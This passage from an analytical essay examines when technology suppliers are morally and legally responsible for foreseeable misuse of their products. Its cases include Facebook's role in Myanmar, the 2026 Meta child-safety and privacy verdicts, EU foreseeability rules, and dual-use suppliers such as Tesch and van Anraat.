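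Courts are less willing to call a product defective when it works as it should and a criminal misuses it. Before Congress protected gunmakers, most claims that ordinary guns were defective failed, because a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working as it should. A claim that voice-cloning software is defective would face the same difficulty. A victim would have a better chance if her claim focused on the missing consent check, but she would also have to persuade a court that the firm owed her a duty of care.

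Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so a claim that a platform should have taken down a harmful post will usually fail. Plaintiffs therefore sue over the platform's design instead. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on such a claim on the same day as the *Cox* decision.

### A moral difference or a choice of words?

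Helping a thief is a different wrong from carelessly making theft easy. If the voice-cloning firm is an accomplice, it has joined in the thefts, as the pharmacy joined in the doctor's drug dealing, whereas carelessness is a separate and usually less serious wrong. The law therefore has a sound moral basis for requiring more proof that a firm was an accomplice.

But the difference between complicity and negligence does not explain all the results. Mexico had to accuse the gunmakers of complicity because Congress had ruled out negligence claims. Sony could not sue for negligence either, because copyright law has its own rules about who is liable for infringement. When a plaintiff can bring only the more serious charge and fails to prove it, we learn very little about whether the company was careless.

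The standard of fault also varies between neighbouring areas of law. Until March 2026, a company that knowingly served a copyright infringer could be liable in much of the United States, but the same conduct now generally doesn't make it liable. In trademark law, the Supreme Court held in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982) that a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, *or has reason to know*, is infringing. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes this older rule as potentially broader than the new ones for copyright and patents. Helping to sell counterfeit goods doesn't seem different enough morally from helping to copy songs to explain the different standards.

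Transnational Litigation Blog describes a similar contrast within terrorism law. The Supreme Court reads the ban on "material support" to terrorist groups broadly enough to cover support for a group's peaceful activities, but it requires culpable participation for aiding and abetting. Congress can evidently choose to base liability on knowledge.

The type of loss also matters. American negligence law generally protects strangers against physical injury but not purely financial loss. Someone cheated out of $50,000 by a scammer using a cloned voice might fail in a negligence claim against the firm that made the cloning tool, while someone injured by a dangerous toy could win with much weaker evidence of fault. The limit is practical, since financial losses can spread almost without end, but a firm can be just as careless when the loss is only financial.

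A company that wins an aiding-and-abetting case has defeated the claim that it took part in someone else's wrongdoing. If it cites the ruling as proof that it did nothing wrong, it is claiming more than the court decided.

### How the EU uses foreseeability

Three recent EU laws require companies to consider foreseeable harm, or make them pay for it, without asking whether they wanted it.

The AI Act (2024) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess the risks of both proper use and such misuse, and reduce them by design as far as is technically feasible. This duty applies even if the provider describes the system's purpose narrowly.

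Voice-cloning software is not on the Act's high-risk list, but since August 2026 the Act has required providers of new systems that generate speech to mark the output as artificial in a way that software can detect. A bank might be able to check a call for the mark, but a frightened mother would not hear it. The Act has separate rules on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

The Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court deciding this must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. If the product is defective, the victim does not have to prove that the company was at fault, and the company owes no less because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized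 psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so the victims of the voice-cloning thefts could not use it to recover their savings.

The Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These include the spread of illegal content and foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must consider how they designed their services and how people use and deliberately manipulate them, then take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

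The laws are at different stages, so in early December 2026 only some of these duties bind anyone:

| EU law | Duty or test based on foreseeability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Assess and reduce foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems | Not yet applicable. Lawmakers agreed to postpone it from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery |
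| Product Liability Directive | Foreseeable use helps decide whether a product is defective | Covers only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. National laws based on a 1985 directive cover earlier ones |
| Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of very large platforms | In force. It has applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023 |

A fourth proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Victims who want to show fault must mostly rely on the ordinary law of each member state.

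The Digital Services Act makes a division similar to the American one. A platform that hosts users' posts is liable for an illegal post only if it knows about the post, or knows of facts that make the illegality obvious, and fails to act quickly. No government may require it to monitor everything its users post. Under the Act, a platform's responsibility therefore depends on what it knew when the complaint is about a particular user's wrong, and on what it could foresee when the complaint is about how it runs its service. Unlike Mexico or Sony, a European regulator can complain about carelessness without having to present it as complicity.

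## How has the standard been applied to social media companies?

Users write nearly all of what appears on social media, and some of them bully classmates, blackmail children or call for massacres. But the companies decide which posts each person sees first, which people the service suggests they meet, and how easy it is to stop looking. Philosophers have mostly asked whether these decisions make the companies answerable for what their users do. The court cases of 2026 were more often about harmful design, or about what the companies told the public.

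### Supplying the space

In *The Ethics of Social Media* (2024), the philosopher Jeffrey Howard starts from everyone's duty to save a drowning person when they can do so without undue burden. A platform that learns of a post endangering somebody can usually delete it with little effort, so it has a duty to do so. This duty supports "notice and takedown", in which a platform removes harmful posts once someone reports them. It does not require the platform to search for such posts, just as it does not require people to hire lifeguards.

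Howard thinks platforms owe more than passers-by do. He argues that anyone who supplies a space where others will foreseeably do wrong, and doesn't take reasonable steps to reduce the wrongdoing, is complicit in it. His examples are a company that won't light its car park, a landlord who should know that his tenant is hiding trafficked children, and the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda before September 2001. A platform that anyone can join is much more like the company with the car park than like the Taliban, who chose their guests and knew who they were.

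Howard uses "complicity" roughly as Lepora and Goodin do, to mean a wrongful contribution that the contributor could foresee. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight, is not complicit, because he had no way of knowing that would happen. An arms dealer who supplies a dictator is complicit in the killings even if he doesn't share the dictator's aims. This is the foreseeability standard, and it is far broader than complicity in American law, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Taamneh* for platforms that knew terrorists were using them.

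The duty has limits. If a car park company had to guarantee there would be no crime, it would have to close, and drivers would lose their parking spaces. Platforms would likewise have to shut down to prevent all abuse, and the public would lose something valuable. Howard therefore asks platforms to search for dangerous posts and delete the ones they find, while accepting that some will get through.

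Howard thinks that amplifying a dangerous post is worse than hosting it. He counts as amplification any visibility a platform gives a post beyond letting people find it by following its author or searching for it, though he admits that any baseline is somewhat arbitrary. A platform can amplify a post by showing it to more people, or by filling a few people's feeds with similar posts until they rarely see a reply. In his view, a platform that recommends a call for violence is like a dealer who sells a terrorist a bigger gun. He holds the platform responsible even if the amplification is only a side effect of software it designed to keep people's attention.

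Some posts become harmful only when they are amplified. One critical comment from a stranger does little damage, but thousands can do a lot. If the company had reason to expect this and the commenters did not, Howard says the company is the only wrongdoer. The complaint is then about the platform's design, since no one has misused it.

### Objections to Howard

Howard agrees that users are responsible for their own posts, but says this doesn't excuse a platform that failed to take reasonable steps.

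Howard spends longer on free speech. Matthew Kramer argued in 2021 that the big platforms have become public forums and must be as neutral between opinions as a government, so they may not ban most hateful speech or advocacy of terrorism. Howard answers that Kramer's view would force Facebook to carry pornography, and that newspapers contribute to public debate by choosing what to print. He adds that a platform, unlike a government, can't imprison anyone. Someone who opposes government bans on hate speech because governments abuse their power can therefore still want platforms to remove it.

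That last reply is less reassuring when one company runs a country's main forum for public discussion. Someone it bans gets no trial and may have nowhere else to speak. Howard accepts that platforms should have to justify their decisions publicly and shouldn't discriminate against particular groups without a good reason, which partly addresses this concern.

A more practical problem is that moderation software makes mistakes. Suppose people post a million comments a day in some language and 1,000 of them call for violence. Software that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would delete 900 dangerous comments and 9,990 innocent ones. Howard counts burdens on the public when he decides what is reasonable, so on his view the platform couldn't let the software delete comments unchecked. It could instead stop recommending flagged comments until somebody had read them. If each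 reviewer read 500 comments a day, this would take about 22 reviewers who know the language.

### "Something bad could happen"

The communication scholar Joseph Reagle applied Lepora and Goodin's account to Facebook in *Digital complicity* (2018). He separates the harm of a product built to consume people's time from the harm of the propaganda that spread on it around the 2016 American election. Facebook designed the product, so he calls the company a principal in the first harm. In the second, the propagandists were the principals and Facebook could at most be complicit. Facebook didn't share their purpose, so its blame depends on how bad the propaganda was, how much the company contributed, and how responsible it was for its own conduct.

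Reagle thinks the argument is mainly about responsibility. Nobody forced Facebook to act as it did, so he asks what it knew. He finds four of Merton's five sources of surprise: Facebook was ignorant of the problem, assumed that the absence of past trouble meant there would be none in the future, focused almost entirely on growth, and believed that its commitment to free speech ruled out interfering. He doesn't treat these as excuses. If Facebook had a duty to understand the harm it might contribute to, its ignorance was negligent. He also rejects the reply that a less scrupulous company would have taken its place, because Facebook could have chosen a course between failure and growth at all costs.

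Reagle's evidence of what Facebook knew is too thin to support his conclusion. He relies mostly on Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice-president, who said in 2017 that "we kind of knew something bad could happen". That remark is vague enough to apply to almost any product. Palihapitiya was also speaking after the election, when hindsight would have made his earlier doubts seem clearer. To show that Facebook should have foreseen a particular kind of misuse, we would want evidence that somebody had described it to the company beforehand, as several people did in Myanmar.

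### Facebook in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. After a Rohingya armed group attacked police posts in August 2017, the army burned villages, killed and raped their inhabitants, and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. For years beforehand, nationalist monks, politicians and soldiers had described the Rohingya on Facebook as vermin and invaders.

Three reports examine Facebook's role in Myanmar. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council published one in 2018, as did BSR, a consultancy that Facebook had hired to assess its effect on human rights there. Amnesty International published the third, *The Social Atrocity*, in 2022. Many dates for the early warnings come from a 2018 Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow.

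| Date | Warnings and harm | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary maker, warns a senior executive about anti-Muslim hate speech | Refers her to colleagues who, she says, could not deal with it |
| July 2014 | A false rape accusation spreads on Facebook and sets off riots in Mandalay. Two people die | Has one Burmese-speaking reviewer, in Dublin |
| March and May 2015 | Two people working in Myanmar give talks at Facebook's headquarters. One compares its role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide | Has two Burmese-speaking reviewers early in the year |
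| June 2016 | | Launches a service in Myanmar that gives phone users free access to Facebook and some other sites |
| August–September 2017 | The army attacks the Rohingya. Chain messages tell Buddhists and Muslims that the other side is about to strike | Acts on the messages after local groups report them |
| March–April 2018 | The head of the UN mission says social media played a "determining role" | Promises dozens more reviewers |
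| August 2018 | The UN mission calls for an investigation of the top generals for genocide | Bans the army's commander and 19 other people and organizations, and admits it was too slow |
| November 2018 | BSR publishes its assessment | Agrees that it had not done enough. Has about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers |

Under the intent standard, Facebook is not to blame for the use of its service to incite violence in Myanmar. The company wanted people there to use the service, but the monks and soldiers who used it to incite violence did so for their own reasons, and Facebook's plans would have succeeded just as well if nobody had.

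In early 2013, Facebook could perhaps have argued that it did not foresee the harm. It does badly under the foreseeability standard after the Mandalay riots, because by then a rumour on its service had already led to deaths. Nobody at Facebook could have known that the army would attack the Rohingya in August 2017, but the company had too few staff who could read Burmese, and more of them would have helped against incitement by anyone. If 100 reviewers cost $50,000 a year each, the total would have been $5 million a year, less than 0.2% of Facebook's 2014 profit of $2.9 billion.

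It is harder to say whether Facebook was also reckless. Employees at headquarters heard the warnings, but the people who set the budget for reviewers may not have. If they didn't, the answer depends on whether to add up what different employees knew. The foreseeability standard avoids this question because it expects a company to make sure such warnings reach whoever can act on them.

Hindsight makes the warnings from Myanmar stand out among those Facebook gets from all over the world. But few of the others can have come from a country where the service had already helped to start a deadly riot, and Facebook didn't have to predict a genocide to see that it needed reviewers who spoke its users' language. It had better excuses for some of the later posts. In October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that soldiers had secretly run pages that seemed to be about pop stars and other celebrities,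 which even a careful reviewer might have missed.

It is unclear how much of the killing Facebook helped to cause. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. The UN mission described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", but said an independent examination was still needed of how far posts had led to violence. BSR stressed that Facebook alone could not fix Myanmar's laws and politics. We can still criticize Facebook for having two reviewers without knowing how many deaths 100 would have prevented.

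Amnesty goes further than the other two and argues that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred. If so, the company was amplifying hateful content, which Howard considers worse than hosting it. Amnesty gives the example of a local campaign that Facebook supported in 2014 by offering stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which people could post under hateful content. According to activists, the software treated the stickers as a sign of interest and showed the hateful posts to more people. This was plainly an accident, but Facebook would have been more likely to notice it if it had employed more people who knew the country.

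Amnesty concludes that Facebook contributed to the harm and so owes the Rohingya a remedy. Refugees in Bangladesh had asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project, and the company refused, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy. If Amnesty is right, the refugees were asking for a remedy they were owed, and the company's policy on philanthropy did not address their request.

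### The Bosworth memo

In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, then a vice-president at Facebook, posted a memo called "The Ugly" to his colleagues. He wrote that connecting people could lead to a death by exposing someone to bullies, and that "maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools". Facebook connected people anyway, he wrote, because it believed that anything that let it connect more people more often was "de facto good".

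When BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, Bosworth said he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that they had never believed the ends justify the means.

The memo does not describe anyone's death as an aim or a means. Someone who accepted its reasoning would easily pass the intent standard but fail the test of double effect, because the memo treats the good as worth the harm before anyone knows how great the harm will be. It also offers no plan to reduce the harm.

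The disavowals matter for judging Bosworth's character and Facebook's official policy. One provocative memo is also weaker evidence of how a whole company makes decisions than the number of reviewers it hired for Myanmar. But even with its conclusion disowned, the memo shows that by mid-2016 at least one senior executive had thought about users causing deaths through bullying and terrorism, and had told his colleagues.

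### The cases of 2026

| Case | Outcome | Misuse or design? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta (child safety) | $375 million in March and $567 million in August | Both, along with deception |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | $6 million in March | Design and failure to warn |
| States' joint suit against Meta | Settlement of $12.2 to $17.1 billion in August | Mainly design and deception |
| New Mexico v. Meta (privacy) | Verdict in September, with the penalty left to the judge | Deception, partly about misuse |

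Meta is the name that Facebook's parent company took in 2021. It also owns Instagram.

#### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found against the two remaining companies.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta asked whether the company was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It also asked whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram would probably endanger minors who used it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", and whether Meta had failed to warn adequately. The jury answered yes to every question, and gave the same answers on the court's form for YouTube. According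 to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question.

These questions follow the foreseeability standard almost word for word, but they apply it to a product's design. A child who scrolls through Instagram at midnight is using it as its makers expected, and she can lose sleep without any third party doing anything wrong. The verdict is therefore of little help in deciding when a company should be held responsible for a blackmailer who uses its product.

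The jury set her losses at $3 million and held Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, for a punitive total of $3 million (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find "malice, oppression, or fraud", and it did so for both companies on a separate *Verdict Form*. The jury could make this finding without deciding that the companies meant to hurt her. California's Civil Code defines malice as either intending an injury or despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The second kind is close to recklessness. Oppression requires conscious disregard and cruel and unjust hardship, while fraud requires a deliberate deception meant to cause a loss or injury.

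The verdict form had one box for malice, oppression and fraud, so we can't tell which the jurors found. All three are worse than carelessness, and the jurors needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter test than the usual "more likely than not". When the defendant is a company, California law also requires that a director, officer or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it, so a jury can't find malice by combining what several junior employees separately knew.

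Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that it isn't social media. As PBS explains, she only had to prove that the companies were a substantial factor in her harm, even if her home life was also a factor. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and its spokesperson repeated that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

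#### New Mexico and the predators

New Mexico's child-safety case deals more directly with misuse, because part of it concerns adults who use Instagram and Facebook to find children. In the first stage, the state accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers, and on 24 March a jury agreed. MLex reports that the jurors found 37,500 wilful violations of the ban on deceptive practices and another 37,500 of the ban on unconscionable ones, and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The finding of wilfulness concerns how Meta treated consumers, and does not imply that Meta wanted predators to succeed.

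A judge decided the second stage. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, held that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares.

Some of the evidence was about whom Meta's software recommended to adults with a sexual interest in children. In a 2019 internal document, Meta's staff reported that 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that if a user's interest is little girls, the product "will be really good at connecting you with little girls".

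This is very strong evidence against Meta under the foreseeability standard. Meta knew about this kind of misuse, had figures for it, and knew which of its features contributed to it. It could have stopped recommending children to such adults without reading anyone's messages. The predators chose to commit their crimes, but Meta's software recommended the victims to them. This is amplification in Howard's sense, applied to people instead of posts.

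During the trial, Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air, arguing that a court may order a factory to clean up its emissions but not to close. The judge adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, what people see on them as the product, and both psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. The comparison fits psychological harm better than sexual exploitation, because exploitation involves a predator's own choice. A judge who relies on the comparison therefore still needs a reason to hold Meta responsible for that choice, and the recommendation figures provide one.

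The court also found that Meta's services are valuable to many people in New Mexico, that other companies share responsibility for the harm, and that Snapchat is the main platform criminals use for sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). It still required Meta to remedy its own contribution. The judge ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, but rejected the state's 15-year plan because it would have covered harms that don't exist yet. PBS reports that he also limited under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month on the platforms and required warnings, that Meta has no deadline for these changes, and that it plans to appeal.

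#### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's best-known case of misused data began with a personality quiz that collected information from about 87 million profiles. Most belonged to friends of the people who took the quiz, because Facebook's rules at the time let apps gather friends' data. The developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

The developer and the consultancy misused the data, but Facebook had built the tool that made this possible. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, asked for the data to be deleted, and told the affected users only in 2018. It could have foreseen that some developer would sell the data he collected, since it gave thousands of developers access and had little means of checking what they did with it.

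A second New Mexico jury considered the affair on 25 September 2026. Schuettler (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that the jury found over 43 million violations of consumer law, for misleading people about how Facebook protected their data and about its later investigations of app developers. The state requested the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which would total more than $215 billion, but the judge will set the amount. Meta's lawyers called the evidence outdated and said the state had found only one other data breach in five years.

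News reports disagree about the rest of the verdict. Schuettler writes that the state failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, while Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of 26 wilful lies. Either way, the jury was judging Facebook's statements. A company that lies about its safeguards commits that wrong itself, so a prosecutor who can prove the lie does not have to settle who is to blame for the misuse.

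#### The settlement

In 2023 a coalition of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively and had lied about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the parties announced a settlement eight days later. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), the settlement covers 47 states, and Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, rising to as much as $17.1 billion if competitors such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states in her case on the day it was announced.

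The terms of Meta's settlement with California mostly concern design. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. for under-18s, both of which only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. A few terms would also help against misuse. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and an independent auditor will check Meta's work.

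The agreement also ends these states' claims over Cambridge Analytica. New Mexico didn't join, so its privacy trial went ahead a month later. A settlement isn't a finding of fault, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of a worse verdict. But the agreed changes are some evidence of which precautions are feasible, so other companies will find it harder to call those changes impossible.

### Is design just another word for speech?

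To get around Section 230, K.G.M.'s lawyers built their case on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The New Mexico judge likewise held that the state's claims concerned Meta's design, not other people's content.

Critics of these cases think the distinction is artificial. They could argue that an endless feed of railway timetables would harm nobody, so the harm to children must come from the posts, and a court that holds a company liable for its feed is regulating speech indirectly. If platforms have to pay damages whenever a jury dislikes the effect of what they show, they may remove lawful posts that some teenagers badly need, such as frank discussions of depression.

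This objection is stronger for some features than for others. A notification at 2 a.m. wakes a child whatever it is about, and recommending a child's account to a predator is dangerous even if neither has posted anything objectionable. But it is hard to explain how showing a girl hundreds of posts about extreme dieting harmed her without mentioning what the posts said. A court can order Meta to stop the late-night notifications without judging any opinion, but it would have much more trouble writing a rule about the diet posts.

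After the September verdict, Meta's spokesperson also said that the company has "a First Amendment right" to manage its platforms as it thinks best, Schuettler reports. The US Supreme Court gave this claim some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it described choosing and arranging other people's posts as expressive activity. The Court left open whether that description covers software that responds only to what users do.

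Meta's claim that its feed is its own considered choice is hard to reconcile with its other main defence, that the harmful material belongs to its users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites, a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's software showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge". A federal appeals court reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, Section 230 did not protect them, because it covers only what other people say. By the same reasoning, a company that describes its feed as its own choice is morally responsible for what it recommends.

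## How has it been applied to suppliers of dual-use goods and surveillance technology?

A company that sells industrial chemicals or spyware may have only a few dozen customers, many of them governments, and often knows much more about what they want its products for than Meta can know about most of its billions of users. This makes it harder for the company to claim that it didn't foresee the harm, so it relies more on claiming that it never wanted it.

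### What makes a technology dual-use

Hähnel notes that the term "dual use" comes from export control, where it referred to civilian goods with military uses. EU law still defines it roughly this way. Ethicists use it more broadly, for anything that can do both great good and serious harm.

In 2007 the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid described the "dual-use dilemma". One of their examples was an Australian pest-control experiment in which scientists altered the mousepox virus and found, to their surprise, that it killed even vaccinated mice. The scientists published the result in 2001, although somebody might use the same technique to make smallpox deadlier. Miller and Selgelid stress that scientists in this position usually intend only good. The dilemma comes from what other people may do with the work. Examining their own motives doesn't help the scientists decide whether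 to publish, because those motives are good either way.

The philosopher John Forge gave a narrower definition, which Riebe, Schmid and Reuter quote in *Creative Uses of IT*. An item is dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone could use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone could use it in an improvised one. Weapons must not be its intended or primary purpose. The maker's intention therefore matters only for separating dual-use items from weapons, and the rest of the definition is about risk. Riebe and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out technology that causes harm without being part of a weapon, which would exclude a lot of surveillance equipment.

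In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that the concept of dual use moves attention from what people intended to how they manage risk. He asks who is in a position to notice a danger and what they can do about it, and he thinks greater risks justify stronger oversight. He also objects to using "dual-use" as an accusation. That objection seems right, because the label describes the product and gives very little information about the seller. To judge the seller, we need to know what it knew about the buyer.

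### Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid. The firm used it to fumigate ships and buildings, and taught soldiers and SS men to kill lice with it. The SS also used it to murder most of the roughly 1.1 million people who died at Auschwitz.

In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill people. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's report *The Zyklon B Case* summarizes the evidence. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, said he had read a travel report in which Tesch described meeting army leaders who planned to kill Jews with prussic acid. According to Sehm, Tesch had suggested gassing them in an enclosed space, as his firm did with vermin, and had offered to train the SS.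 A stenographer said that Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of the gas a month.

Tesch denied knowing about the gassings. His lawyer also argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime unless the material was necessarily meant for killing people. This argument resembles the Betamax rule, but the court convicted Tesch anyway. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the court had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew what it was for. The prosecution did not have to show that the accused wanted anyone to die.

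The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged. If Sehm told the truth, Tesch had helped to plan the killing and was much more than an indifferent supplier. The stenographer's account fits a man who was horrified by what his customer was doing but kept selling to it.

Weinbacher's case is a better test of the knowledge standard, and a more troubling one. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and earned a commission on its profits. But no witness or document directly showed that he knew about the murders. The prosecution argued that so competent a businessman must have realized that the deliveries to Auschwitz were too large for delousing. His lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so even a million murders would not have made the orders look unusual. If that was correct, the size of the orders was weak evidence that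 Weinbacher knew. A conviction on this charge required that he actually knew, which is easy to confuse with whether he should have known, especially after a crime this terrible.

Drosihn's acquittal shows that knowledge alone was not enough to convict. The judge advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, nothing he knew about them could make him guilty.

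Tesch's lawyer also asked for mercy, arguing that the SS would have found another way without him. This "someone else would supply it" excuse did not change the sentence.

### Chemicals for Iraq

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint-pen ink and textiles, as the German newspaper Jungle World explains. It is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan during the 1980s and sold it to Saddam Hussein's Iraq through companies in several countries. Iraq turned it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population, killing thousands of civilians.

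In *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights quotes at length from the Dutch appeal court judgment that convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2007. According to that judgment, other suppliers had stopped by 1984 at the latest, many under growing international pressure. From 1985 Iraq depended completely on van Anraat for the chemical he sold it, so he could hardly say that Iraq would have got it elsewhere.

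According to The Irish Times' *Man on charges of supplying chemicals to Saddam*, Van Anraat said in his defence that he did not know what Iraq intended, and that he stopped supplying it after the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. The prosecutor said he had continued. As the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains, the appeal court found he was aware that Iraq was making mustard gas from his chemical, was fighting a long war and had already used the gas. This was enough, without Halabja, to show he knew that Iraq would use the gas again in the ordinary course of events.

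Dutch law would have accepted less, because complicity requires only that someone knowingly accept a reasonable chance that a crime will follow. Dutch lawyers count this as a form of intent, although it is closer to what the *Model Penal Code* calls recklessness. People who agree that blame requires "intent" can therefore still disagree about van Anraat if some mean that he must have wanted the attacks and others mean that he went ahead despite the risk.

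Van Anraat knew about the gas, but he was acquitted of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he had accepted even a reasonable chance that Iraq meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

The appeal court assumed that van Anraat had acted "exclusively in pursuit of large gains", not out of sympathy for the regime's aims, but did not treat this as an excuse. It sentenced him to 17 years in prison, which the Dutch Supreme Court later cut by six months because the case had taken so long. The appeal court also warned other traders that without "increased vigilance" they too could become involved in very serious crimes. This warning goes further than the verdict, which was based on what van Anraat knew, because traders need vigilance to discover what they don't already know.

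### Purpose or knowledge?

An American court applied a much stricter test to Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company with a stake in a consortium in southern Sudan. The Sudanese government, which was fighting a civil war there, attacked and drove out civilians who lived near the oil fields. Victims sued Talisman under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims over violations of international law. They said the company had helped the government by improving airstrips that military aircraft used, paying royalties and giving the army logistical support.

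In *The Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy, Inc* (2009), the Second Circuit held, on what it described as the decisive issue, that accomplice liability requires "purpose rather than knowledge alone" (quoted in Transnational Dispute Management). The victims had to show that Talisman gave substantial practical help in order to make the abuses easier, and they could not. The consortium, not Talisman, owned and ran the airstrips, and there was no evidence that anyone at Talisman meant the government to use them for attacks on civilians. The trial judge was willing to assume that oil money paid for weapons, but thought this insufficient without evidence that Talisman had directed the money to the military or meant to aid the attacks.

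International law supports both tests. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1998 that knowledge is enough, and relied partly on the Tesch case. But in another post-war trial, in 1949, an American tribunal acquitted the banker Karl Rasche of a charge based on loans to SS businesses that used slave labour, although it thought he knew where the money was going. It compared lending money to selling any other commodity.

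The choice between intent and foreseeable harm as the standard matters a great deal in the Van Anraat case, because if he wanted only money, he could have known everything about the attacks without intending any of them.

| Test | What the supplier must have had in mind | Result for van Anraat |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, as in Talisman | An aim of helping the crime | Probably not liable, if he wanted only money |
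| Knowledge, as in the Tesch trial | Knowledge that the customer would use the product for the crime | Liable |
| Accepted risk, as in Dutch law | Knowing acceptance of a reasonable chance of the crime | Liable |
| Foreseeability standard | Nothing, if the supplier should have foreseen the harm and took too little care | To blame |

A prosecutor could argue that he meets the first test because his later profits depended on the attacks. He made about twenty shipments, and Iraq would not have kept ordering unless it kept using up the gas. But a glazier's profits also depend on broken windows, and that doesn't mean he wants anyone to break them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Second Circuit Adopts the Purpose Test for Aiding and Abetting Liability* (2009) notes that courts may infer a purpose from the circumstances. If they may infer it just because someone knew and carried on, the purpose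 test is no different from the knowledge test.

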